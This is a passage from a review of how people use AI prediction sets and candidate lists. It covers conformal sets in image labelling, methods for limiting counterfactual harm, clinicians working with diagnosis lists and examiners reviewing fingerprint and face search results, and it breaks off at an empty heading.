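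Sets grow on shifted data only if the classifier becomes less sure as it becomes less accurate. If a change makes it confidently wrong, the sets stay short and omit the correct label. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an image to fool the classifier. They also note that their corruptions made the task harder for people. If a change affected only the classifier, people would have more reason to ignore the classifier, and a set full of wrong labels could do more harm. On the hard corrupted photographs with larger sets, participants gained nothing even at 90% coverage, so lower coverage would probably have left them worse off than with no help.

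### Withholding sets, and a comparison with cardiologists

Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding predictions for hard, unusual photographs that need very large sets, which is close to what Babbar and colleagues did by handing cases over. *Should I stay or should I show?* reports a newer test of this idea on the ImageNet16H photographs. Each participant labelled 20 photographs and could see a conformal set for at most 6 or 14 of them. Accuracy was 80% when the system chose which photographs to show sets for and 77% when participants chose.

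The same work includes a single-prediction task in which participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Who chose when to show the prediction made no clear difference to accuracy (82% and 83%). Participants followed the predicted label 96% of the time when they had asked for it, but 85% when it appeared unrequested. In earlier data on the two tasks, showing the prediction for every email lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while showing a set for every photograph raised it from about 77% to 85%. The tasks and classifiers differed, so this contrast doesn't show that sets are more helpful than single predictions.

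In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) had 62 cardiologists read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis for each recording and the other received a set. The cardiologists with sets were more accurate, especially in complex cases (d = 0.53) and among those with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). This is the clearest result in favour of sets over single predictions. But the researchers simulated the advice instead of running a working system, so the size of the advantage depends on how often they made the single suggestion wrong and how often they put the right diagnosis in the set.

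## Protecting answers the person would have got right alone

A system can raise a person's accuracy and still turn some of her right answers into wrong ones. In this invented example, an expert answers ten cases alone, and the last column shows how she would have answered them under forced choice:

| Case | Alone | Set contains the true label | With the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | yes | right |
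| 2 | right | yes | right |
| 3 | right | yes | right |
| 4 | right | yes | right |
| 5 | right | yes | right |
| 6 | right | no | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | yes | right |
| 8 | wrong | yes | right |
| 9 | wrong | yes | right |
| 10 | wrong | yes | wrong |

With the sets she gets eight cases right instead of six, but she loses case 6. Such a loss is *counterfactual harm*: a case the person gets wrong with the system but would have got right alone. In their 2024 work on controlling it, Straitouri and colleagues define the harm in one case as

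**harm = max(0, right alone − right with the system)**

where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If her answer with the system could vary, the harm is the expected value of this expression. Average harm is then the probability that she is right alone and wrong with the system, which is 0.1 in the table. Accuracy rises by the gains minus the losses, 0.3 − 0.1, so the rise alone doesn't reveal the loss.

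Straitouri and colleagues start from the medical principle "first, do no harm". If the ten cases are patients, the patient in case 6 does not benefit from the better diagnoses of the other three. But a doctor who stops using the sets to protect that patient leaves those three with wrong diagnoses. The method therefore lets the designer limit average harm instead of ruling out all harm.

### Estimating harm from unaided answers

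Nobody can observe harm directly, because the same person would have to answer the same case for the first time twice, once alone and once with the system. An experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without the system measures only the average accuracy of each group. If people are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with the system, harm could be anything from 0 to 20%. It is zero if everyone who would have been right alone is also right with the system, and 20% if every error made with the system replaces an answer that would have been right.

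Counterfactual monotonicity removes this uncertainty: a person who is right alone stays right with any set that contains the true label. Average harm is then the share of cases where the person is right alone and the set lacks the true label. A designer can estimate this before anyone uses the system, from unaided answers and the sets the classifier would have produced. Straitouri and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by Richens, Beard and Thompson, which starts from the answers people give with the system. Under that definition, the designer would have to deploy a system that might cause harm before measuring the harm.

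Under this assumption, sets with 95% coverage cause at most 5% harm. They cause less if the person would have got some of the missed cases wrong anyway, so a 5% limit on harm can allow smaller sets than a 5% limit on misses.

Interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption, only compares averages. Suppose 20 out of 100 people mislabel a photograph when they work alone. With a shorter set that contains the true label, at most 20 out of 100 would mislabel it, but they could be 20 different people. Average harm then lies between two bounds:

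- **at least** P(right alone, truth outside the set)
- **at most** P(right alone, truth outside the set) + P(wrong alone, truth in the set)

The lower bound holds under forced choice even without the assumption. For the ten cases above, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.5.

The lower and upper bounds on harm are far apart in real data too. For VGG-19 and the photographs from the forced-choice experiment, the upper bound was about 23% at every cut-off, which is also the share of answers people get wrong alone. The upper bound is the same even for a system that shows all sixteen labels, which cannot harm people because it leaves them unaided. The weaker assumption is easier to defend, but here it is not enough to guarantee that harm stays below any limit under 23%.

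### Choosing a cut-off that keeps harm below a limit

Straitouri and colleagues choose the cut-off with *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other kinds of loss. They need n calibration cases, each with its true label and an unaided answer. For every cut-off they count the losses, meaning the cases that the person got right and whose set would omit the true label. A cut-off passes if

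**(losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ harm limit**

The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the possibility that the next case is a loss. With 120 calibration cases, a 5% limit allows up to five losses and a 1% limit allows none. With fewer than 99 cases, no cut-off can meet a 1% limit.

Longer sets never add losses, so if one cut-off passes, all looser ones do too, and the designer can pick the most accurate of them. This guarantee has the same limits as the one for coverage, and it also relies on counterfactual monotonicity. Under the weaker assumption, the designer has to limit both parts of the upper bound. The second part grows with the size of the sets, so any permitted cut-offs lie between two values, and there may be none.

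The researchers tested the method on unaided answers to ImageNet16H photographs at distortion levels 80, 95 and 110, with five classifiers and harm limits of 1% and 5%. They used the choice formula to predict people's accuracy with each system. For VGG-19 at level 110, they also used the real answers from the forced-choice experiment.

Every system that left out any labels caused some harm. The cut-offs that the method accepted usually kept harm below the limit, but it also rejected many that would have done so, because a small calibration set gives an uncertain estimate of harm.

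At distortion level 110, the most accurate cut-offs exceeded the 1% limit on harm. Straitouri and colleagues plot the trade-off but do not state by how many percentage points the limit lowers accuracy. The reduction may be small, because they note that cut-offs with harm close to 1% were also the most accurate, and the method accepted these more often when it had more calibration cases. They found almost no trade-off at the two lower distortion levels.

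Very short sets make people lose more of the answers they would have got right alone. VGG-19's top label is wrong for about 15% of the photographs at level 110. The upper bound of 23% matches people's unaided error rate only if people working alone correctly label about half of the photographs whose sets lack the true label. Forcing people to accept the top label would therefore turn about 8% of their answers from right to wrong and about 15% from wrong to right. Accuracy would rise from 77% to 85%, but people would lose roughly one in ten of the answers they had right.

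### Starting from the person's own candidates

Another way to protect a person's right answers is to ask for them first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person names the labels she thinks plausible, and the system then removes some and adds others. The final set has to meet two requirements:

- **keep the truth:** P(final set omits the true label, given that the person named it) ≤ ε
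- **add the truth:** P(final set contains the true label, given that the person missed it) ≥ 1 − δ

The designer chooses ε and δ, and the best rule is the one that meets both requirements with the smallest sets on average. The paper proves that this rule uses two cut-offs on the classifier's probabilities, one for labels the person named and one for labels she didn't. As in Ha's rule, a label has to be probable enough to justify making the set larger. The cut-offs differ because including each kind of label helps meet a different requirement.

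The skin photograph has probabilities of 0.55 for eczema, 0.25 for psoriasis, 0.15 for ringworm and 0.05 for melanoma. If the doctor names psoriasis and melanoma, and her labels need a probability of at least 0.10 to stay while new ones need 0.40 to enter, the final set is eczema and psoriasis. The system has removed melanoma, which the doctor may have named because of something the photograph doesn't show. The first requirement limits how often the system removes a correct label, but a missed melanoma counts the same as any other miss. Setting ε to zero would keep every label she named and make the sets longer.

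The designer calibrates the system by splitting past cases according to whether the person's set contained the true label, then running ordinary conformal prediction on each group to get its cut-off. Both guarantees then hold for new cases from the same source, however accurate the classifier and the person are. But a skilled person's sets rarely miss the true label, which leaves few cases for setting the cut-off for adding labels. If her sets contain the truth 96% of the time, only about 40 of 1,000 past cases can be used for this.

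The paper tested this on ImageNet16H with VGG-19, and on synthetic patient records with two language models in the role of the classifier. Each cell gives the coverage and the average number of labels:

| Task and size of the starting list | Starting set | Edited set | Classifier's own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, distortion 125, one label | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| Photographs, distortion 125, two labels | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
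| Photographs, distortion 95, one label | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| Photographs, distortion 95, two labels | 96%, 2.00 | 98%, 1.77 | 98%, 2.10 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

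At distortion 125 the system could drop 5% of the true labels in the starting sets and had to recover 70% of those they missed. At distortion 95 the figures were 1% and 80%. (The paper's results list the share recovered under δ, although its definition uses δ for the share still missed. The coverage figures add up only on the first reading.)

At about the same coverage, the edited sets are slightly smaller than the classifier's own sets when the classifier is strong and much smaller when it is weak. The difference is about a fifth of a label or a little more with GPT-5, and between two and six labels with GPT-4o. The person's contribution will therefore shrink as classifiers improve.

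No person proposed a set in these tests. For the photographs, the starting set was the labels that several people had chosen most often. This crowd answer was right 72% of the time at distortion 125, whereas a single person was right 60% of the time in the simulations by De Toni and colleagues. For the patients, the starting set came from the list of possible diagnoses that a rule-based program had written into each record. A doctor naming her own candidates might leave out different diagnoses.

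### Why several rounds need cut-offs that keep changing

Calibration on past cases assumes that people will keep naming labels as before. A doctor who notices that the system reliably adds rare diseases may stop listing them, and the old cut-offs then no longer fit. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* therefore includes a version of its method that adjusts the cut-offs after each case. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the step size is 0.02. When the person has named the true label, the system loosens the cut-off by 0.019 if it dropped that label and tightens it by 0.001 if it kept it, so the adjustments balance when it drops one such label in twenty. In a test that switched the starting lists from two labels to three partway through, the adjusted cut-offs stayed close to their targets while fixed ones drifted.

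With one round per case, the person makes a proposal before seeing the system's set, so the set cannot affect it. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations, where the set shown in one round can affect what the person proposes in the next. If the system removes melanoma in the first round, the doctor may leave it out in the second. With a looser cut-off, the system would have kept melanoma, and she might have kept it too. Past conversations show only how people responded to the sets they saw, so a designer cannot use them to work out what would have happened with another cut-off, and the system has to learn while people are using it.

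The user first decides what counts as harm. It could be harm if the system omits the truth in any round in which the person named it, or only if she had named it twice in a row. After each problem, once the true answer is known, the system loosens or tightens its cut-offs for the next one. Over T problems with step size η, the share with harm is at most

**ε + (1 + η) / (ηT)**

With η = 0.1 and 1,000 problems, the excess over ε is 1.1 percentage points. The bound needs no assumptions about how people behave, but it limits harm as a share of all problems. If a person would get only half of the problems right alone, a 5% limit allows the system to omit the correct label for 10% of that half.

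### Counting shapes, and a simulated physician

Noorani and colleagues tried this with 50 Prolific participants, who did 20 problems each. A participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many triangles, squares or stars it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. A language model that had seen a noisy copy of the picture replied with a set of numbers. The participant then saw the picture again for half a second, revised the range, received a second set and gave a final range. Three versions of the system had different targets:

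| Version | Allowed harm | Allowed failures to add the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

In version A, participants whose first range contained the right number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the system's set included that number and 35.3% when the set omitted it. In version B, participants who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the system's set included it and 6.4% when it didn't. These comparisons probably overstate the effect of the sets, because the system may have omitted the right number mostly on crowded pictures, where participants were unsure and likely to change their guess anyway.

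The comparison between versions is fairer, because the researchers assigned participants to versions at random. Participants abandoned right answers more often in B than in A, and corrected wrong ones more often in A than in C. But each version had only about 17 participants, and no group worked without the system. The study therefore shows that the targets influence people's answers, but not whether participants did better than they would have with a second look and no help.

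In the larger test, a simulation, GPT-4o-mini played a physician who knew a patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played an assistant who saw other findings. The simulated physician named two diagnoses in each of up to six rounds. It also lost more right answers when the system could cause more harm. But its instructions included a statement that the assistant had evidence it lacked and a warning against stubbornly repeating its previous answer, so a real physician might be less easily swayed.

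### What it costs to answer first

When the person answers before seeing the system's candidate labels, she has to search through all the possible labels herself. With ImageNet's thousand categories, that search is most of the work.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may not take much longer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's opinion from the start, and the others saw it only after recording their own. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

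The radiologists who answered first hardly used the advice, revising only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, and they rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. On findings where experts usually agree, their accuracy was 66% when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% in the other group, and 94% when it was right, compared with 96%. Answering first seems to have made them less influenced by both good and bad advice. The AI was usually right, and Fogliato and colleagues found slightly lower overall accuracy in this group (90% compared with 91%), though the difference could be due to chance.

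An AI that sees the person's answer can also be influenced by it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians, with either the AI or the clinician giving an opinion first. They report 85% accuracy when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with the usual resources. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it went second, but only 3% when it went first. The single-round method avoids this problem if the classifier computes its probabilities without seeing the person's list. In the multi-round version, the language model receives the whole conversation, so it may start to agree with the person's mistakes.

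In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the person and the AI judge each case independently, and a human approves the final choice. This approach did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

Someone must still choose a final answer from the edited set. At distortion 125, the crowd's favourite label was right 72% of the time, and the edited set that started from it contained the truth 88% of the time. The person choosing must therefore pick the true label in at least 82% of the cases where the set contains it, or the editing makes the answers worse. The photograph and diagnosis tests measured only coverage and size, so they don't show whether people would manage this. The first requirement doesn't protect the final choice either. A doctor who rightly suspected psoriasis may change her mind when she sees eczema added to her list,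 but the system records no harm because psoriasis is still in the set.

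## Lists of possible diagnoses and codes for clinicians

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain usually keeps a list of possible explanations in mind, called a *differential diagnosis*, until an examination or test rules some out. Because doctors already work this way, they might make better use of several suggestions than crowd workers naming photographs do. Most experiments with clinicians have used fixed-length lists or displays of every possible diagnosis, not sets whose length depends on the case.

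### Ten codes to choose from, or one already filled in

Before researchers can study thousands of hospital notes, someone has to mark each medical term and match it to a code from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. This takes medical knowledge. In a note such as "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc", "dc" means stopping a drug, but elsewhere it can mean discharge from hospital. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of help with this task on 18 people they describe as clinicians. Four had finished medical school and 14 were in their third or fourth year.

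In the first stage, participants highlighted a term and chose a code for it, either by searching the whole vocabulary or, if the system offered suggestions, by picking from a list of ten. Five participants had no suggestions, six saw the normal list, and seven saw a weakened list that left out the right code for a quarter of the less obvious terms. The normal list contained the right code 83% of the time and the weakened one 73%.

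Both lists halved the median time per code, from six seconds to three. The median participant with the normal list found and correctly coded 80% of the terms, compared with 76% without suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants were good at noticing when the system couldn't handle a term. They searched further for only 17% of terms when both lists contained the right code, but for more than 80% when neither did. All three groups coded about half of those harder terms correctly. Participants did worse when the researchers had removed from their list a code that the system would normally have found. They searched further for 73% of these terms and coded 53% correctly, compared with 76% for the other two groups. Some chose a close but wrong code, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have found "echocardiogram". Participants seem to have learned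 which terms the system could handle and to have judged the list partly by the term, which stops working if the system starts failing on familiar cases.

In the second stage, the system marked terms itself and filled in one code for each, which participants could accept with a click, change or delete. They accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. The median participant accepted wrong codes 17% of the time, but individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%, and skill at the task did not explain the variation. Ten participants accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Flags showing the system's confidence had no noticeable effect.

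The larger problem was that participants with pre-filled codes missed more of the less obvious terms that the system had skipped. They marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for participants without pre-filled codes. They also marked fewer such terms than they had in the first stage, yet all of them said the pre-filled codes made the remaining terms easier to find. Some participants had rushed through the terms already marked and then scanned the rest of the text. Levy and colleagues had worried beforehand about this tunnel vision, in which people stay focused on what the system provides.

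This is weak evidence that ten codes are better than one. The list of ten appeared only after a participant had found a term, so it could not discourage her from looking for terms. The pre-filled codes came with the terms already marked, and participants could still open the list of ten. Only three people in the second stage worked without pre-filled codes. The results better support letting people find the problem themselves before the system suggests answers.

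### All seven diagnoses with their probabilities

A much larger experiment compared ways of displaying a classifier's output. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They diagnosed magnified images of skin lesions in batches of 28, with four examples of each of seven diagnoses. They answered each image alone and then again with one of four kinds of help:

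- the classifier's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the classifier's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

The classifier's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the earlier raters' answers also helped. The probability of malignancy did not help, because it cannot distinguish one benign condition from another. The similar images did not help either. Participants took 16.5 seconds per answer with them, instead of about five, and opened them less and less often.

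No group saw only the top diagnosis, so the experiment can't show that seven probabilities are better than a single prediction. Participants seem to have used the seven probabilities much like a single prediction, since those who changed their minds almost always switched to the classifier's top diagnosis. They used the rest of the list mostly to check their own answers. Those who disagreed with the top diagnosis typically kept their own only if the classifier ranked it second or third.

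The accuracy of 77.0% is also close to the classifier's own accuracy of 77.7% when each diagnosis counts equally, as in these batches. The combination clearly beat the classifier only when the researchers pooled many people's answers and added the classifier's probabilities, which gave an accuracy of 81.0%.

A display of all seven diagnoses has 100% coverage because it always includes the right one, but it can still mislead. In a follow-up with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues rearranged some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest and the right one had a low probability. The median participant gained 9.5 points from the correct probabilities and lost 6.3 from the altered ones, and even the most experienced participants were susceptible.

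Experience mattered more when the classifier was working properly. Participants with over ten years' experience gained 13.4 points on images where they had hesitated, which the researchers took as a sign of doubt, but gained nothing where they had answered quickly. These figures are rough because there were only 15 such participants. Folgado and colleagues' cardiologists showed a similar pattern, with larger gains among the less experienced. A newer skin classifier does worse than doctors with more than ten years' experience but better than those with less than three, according to HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026).

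### On the list, or at the top of it

Many medical studies count a doctor as successful if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on her list. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, measured both whether the right diagnosis was on the list and whether it came first. They gave 20 board-certified internists 302 case reports published as diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors read each case, and each wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using internet search and reference works. The other could also question AMIE, a Google language model trained for diagnosis, starting with a suggested request for the ten most likely diagnoses. A specialist who had seen the full report then checked the lists.

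| Who made the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Share of those lists with it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 15.9% | 33.6% | 47% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 55% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% | 49% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 49% |

The share of cases in which doctors listed the right diagnosis was 7.3 percentage points higher with AMIE than with search. The share in which they ranked it first was only 0.9 points higher, a difference of about three cases out of 302. AMIE mostly helped doctors get the right diagnosis onto their lists and did not make them better at choosing from those lists.

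The final figures somewhat understate AMIE's effect because the AMIE group started with less accurate lists. With AMIE, doctors added the right diagnosis to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. Subtracting these net gains from the final figures puts the right diagnosis on about 31% of the first lists in the AMIE group and 36% in the search group. The share rose by about 20 percentage points with AMIE and about eight with search. The AMIE group may also have ranked the right diagnosis first less often at the start.

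Which column matters depends on what the doctor can do next. A doctor who has to start treatment tonight needs the right diagnosis at the top of the list. If she has a few days and a safe test for each candidate, sixth place may be good enough, because the test can confirm the diagnosis. The option of testing makes a list more useful to a doctor than to someone labelling a photograph, who has no test to order. But tests cost money and can do harm, and the lists grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses without help to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. The study ended once the lists were made, so it does not show whether the extra candidates would have led to better care.

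The doctors would have done better in both columns if they had copied AMIE's list. In interviews, they described filtering out suggestions that looked wrong or irrelevant. They also tended to keep the diagnoses they had written down first, and McDuff and colleagues suspect that asking for an unaided list first made this worse.

### Before or after the doctor has formed a view

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) tested the timing of diagnostic suggestions. They asked 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. Each GP read a short introduction and then requested whatever history, examination findings and test results they wanted.

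The researchers randomly divided the GPs into three groups. One group saw no suggestions. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The late group first gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of the alternatives that their questions had not ruled out. The early lists had 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds.

GPs were right 63% of the time without a list, 69% with an early list and 65% with a late one. Only the early list was clearly better than none, adding about one correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The difference between early and late lists is less certain because their margins of error overlap.

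Kostopoulou and colleagues expected early lists to work better because doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds, and these guide what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A GP who settles on bronchitis may never ask the question that would point to asthma. By the time a late list appears, the evidence she has collected may already favour her first idea. GPs with early lists did not ask noticeably more questions or take longer, so any effect on their questioning was on which questions they asked.

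The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment also used advice less when they gave their own answer before seeing it, whether the advice was good or bad. Showing a list early is therefore more likely to help a doctor who would have missed the diagnosis, but also more likely to distract one who would have got it right.

Kostopoulou and colleagues' cases favoured the list. In all nine, the right diagnosis was less common than its main competitor, so it helped to consider less obvious diagnoses. Most patients who see a GP about a cough have a common illness, and for them a reminder of 17 alternatives might lead to needless tests. The early list also always contained the right diagnosis, which no real system can guarantee. Even so, GPs who had read it were wrong in 31% of cases.

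Getting doctors to look at a late list is also a problem. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses, in which junior doctors in children's clinics consulted it only about 2% of the time. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, people who did consult Isabel added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes and removed none. However, they also dropped important tests from their plans in 44 episodes, so a better list of diagnoses did not always come with a better plan.

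An older evaluation by Friedman and colleagues, summarised by Kostopoulou and colleagues, found a modest effect for two other programs, Iliad and QMR. In it, 144 internists listed up to six diagnoses for difficult cases and then used one of the programs. The share of lists with the right diagnosis rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. As in most of McDuff and colleagues' results, a list counted as a success if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on it.

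### Conformal sets that clinicians have not used

None of these experiments used conformal sets. The main exception is the study by Folgado and colleagues, which simulated the advice. It also found that adding a written explanation relevant to the case improved the cardiologists' accuracy (d = 0.62), about as much as sets helped the less experienced ones. Most other clinical work on conformal prediction measures only coverage and set size, without having clinicians choose from the sets.

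Some researchers have compared the sets with disagreements among clinicians. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* used images that several experts had each labelled. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too. A conference abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) looked at 56 skin samples on which pathologists had split three to two. The set contained the minority's label in 64% of them. Such a set might prompt a useful second look or just prolong the disagreement. The abstract calls for tests in real practice of how sets affect pathologists' work.

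Sets can also have high coverage but be of little use. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) sorted patient records into Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism (a group of rarer diseases with similar symptoms) and healthy. The system's single predictions were right for 89% of all records but for only 53 of the 513 patients with atypical parkinsonism. Conformal sets with an average of 1.85 labels contained the right label for 503 of those patients. But another version of the system included Parkinson's disease in every set, which gave it 100% coverage for that disease but meant it could never help a doctor rule the disease out.

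Sets with one label need care too, because a busy clinic may be tempted to accept them unchecked. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the coverage guarantee does not apply to them separately. If 500 of 1,000 sets have one label and overall coverage is 90%, all 100 misses could be among those 500, which would then be right only 80% of the time. In the paper's measurements, sets with one label did better than the target, but that depends on how well the classifier's confidence tracks its errors.

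### Should every missed diagnosis count the same?

Coverage counts a missed melanoma the same as a missed case of mild eczema, though only the melanoma is likely to be fatal. In a clinic with 20 melanomas among 1,000 patients, a 90% coverage target allows 100 misses, which could include all 20 melanomas.

One solution is to set a stricter target for the dangerous disease. The study of Parkinson's disease set a target of 95% for atypical parkinsonism and 90% for the other two labels. Another is to extend Ha's rule, which adds a label if its probability is at least λ, by multiplying each probability by how serious it would be to miss that label. In the skin example, if λ is 0.20 and missing a melanoma counts ten times as much as other misses, melanoma scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 and is added to the set.

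This rule causes more false alarms because it includes melanoma whenever its probability is at least 0.02. If that happened for 400 of the 1,000 patients, at least 19 out of 20 warnings would be false, and the doctor might stop paying attention to them. With a high enough weight, melanoma would appear in every set, and the doctor would learn nothing from the warning.

A set that includes melanoma doesn't protect the patient if the doctor still chooses routine follow-up. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), Li and Yu therefore measure how often a severe case leads to a harmful action. Their system links each set to an action, such as a biopsy or an urgent referral, and each action has a penalty for each disease. For melanoma, the penalty is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for the urgent pathway. When the classifier gives a severe disease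 a high probability, the system avoids sets that would lead to a harmful action.

On chest X-rays, this cut the share of severe cases that received no action from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average cost of the actions tripled, from 0.39 to 1.18, because the system was more cautious with everyone. Always taking the safest action would have raised it to 2.94. Five clinicians helped specify the costs and limits. Li and Yu tested the system only on past images, so the results assume that doctors would follow its recommendations.

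Tschandl and colleagues observed doctors' decisions in a small test with 11 doctors. The doctors reconsidered lesions they had treated earlier, now with the classifier's seven probabilities, and without knowing that the patients were their own. They switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it for 7 of 45 benign lesions, with no increase in such switches for malignant ones. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a rare but serious mistake.

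Rare diseases may also provide too few cases to show that a system is safe. Li and Yu's safety test included 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The system made no harmful choice in any of them, but they still could not certify an error rate below 5%. A system that fails 5% of the time has about a 12% chance of making no errors in 42 cases (0.95⁴² ≈ 0.12). Because they were testing many versions of the system at once, they needed much stronger evidence than for a single test, and could only conclude that the error rate was below 21.6%. By the same calculation, they would have needed about 200 cases without an error to certify a rate below 5%, and about 1,000 to certify one below 1%.

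*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) similarly warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few calibration cases because the usual coverage guarantee holds for any number of them.

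## Candidate lists in fingerprint and face comparison

When police search a database for whoever left a fingerprint, that person may not be in it. The search usually returns a list of similar prints anyway, and an examiner has to decide whether any of them matches. Passport offices use face recognition in much the same way, to catch people applying under a second name. Both tasks differ from medical diagnosis, where the list may omit the right answer but the patient does have some condition. Studies of fingerprint and face comparison show how people, including professionals, use a list when the right answer may be "none of these".

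### How a search produces its list

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how a fingerprint search works. An examiner uploads a mark from a crime scene, and the software finds features such as points where a ridge ends or splits. It compares the pattern of these features with the prints in its database and ranks the prints by similarity. The examiner then typically compares the mark with the top 10 to 20 prints. Face recognition software also ranks candidates by similarity, using a numerical description of each face.

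According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test for the UK Home Office, a face search generally has two settings: the number of candidates to return and the minimum similarity score. The test assumed up to 200 candidates for searches after a crime and up to six when an officer photographs someone with a mobile device. The list has a fixed length unless a minimum score is set, in which case its length can vary and it can be empty.

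Unlike a conformal set, a candidate list has no stated coverage. Testers measure how often the list includes the right person, but only in searches for people who are in the database. Suppose the list includes the right person in 95% of those searches, and 40% of the people police search for are in the database. The list then includes the right person in 38% of all searches. Conformal prediction would not fix this by itself, because it assumes that the true label is among the classifier's possible labels.

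A minimum score can solve the problem if the software separates matches from strangers well enough. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the top candidate was right in all 3,513 searches for people in a database of about 180,000 photographs. With a suitable minimum score, searches for people outside the database correctly returned no candidates. However, most of the test photographs were clear and well posed, and the software may not separate matches from strangers as well when searching with a blurred frame from a security camera.

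### Where fingerprint examiners look

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested 23 working fingerprint examiners, who believed the test cases were ordinary casework. Each examiner compared 160 marks of medium or low quality with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, and the group made 55,200 comparisons. Each mark had five versions of its list. One lacked the matching print, and the others had it at the top, near the top, low down or at the bottom. Different examiners saw different versions, and about half of the lists they saw contained the match. They judged every candidate as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

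The examiners missed 27.4% of the matches, either by ruling them out or by calling them inconclusive. They missed 26.2% when the match was at the top of the candidate list, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% low down and 26.3% at the bottom. These differences could be due to chance.

Position had a clearer effect on time. Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it came first than when the same print appeared further down. They missed matches more often in quick comparisons, and in those comparisons they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top. But the examiners chose how long to spend, so the study can't show that haste caused the misses. The study is better evidence that order affects attention than that it changes how many matches examiners find.

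Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these, the examiner had named more than one match for the same mark, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to position, because some errors occurred on lists with the real match further down. However, the software puts the most similar wrong prints near the top whether or not the list contains the match, so their similarity to the mark could also explain the pattern.

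Label order may also matter in prediction sets. The trials by Cresswell and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues did not vary it, so some of a set's effect may come from its first label.

### Choosing from eight passport photographs

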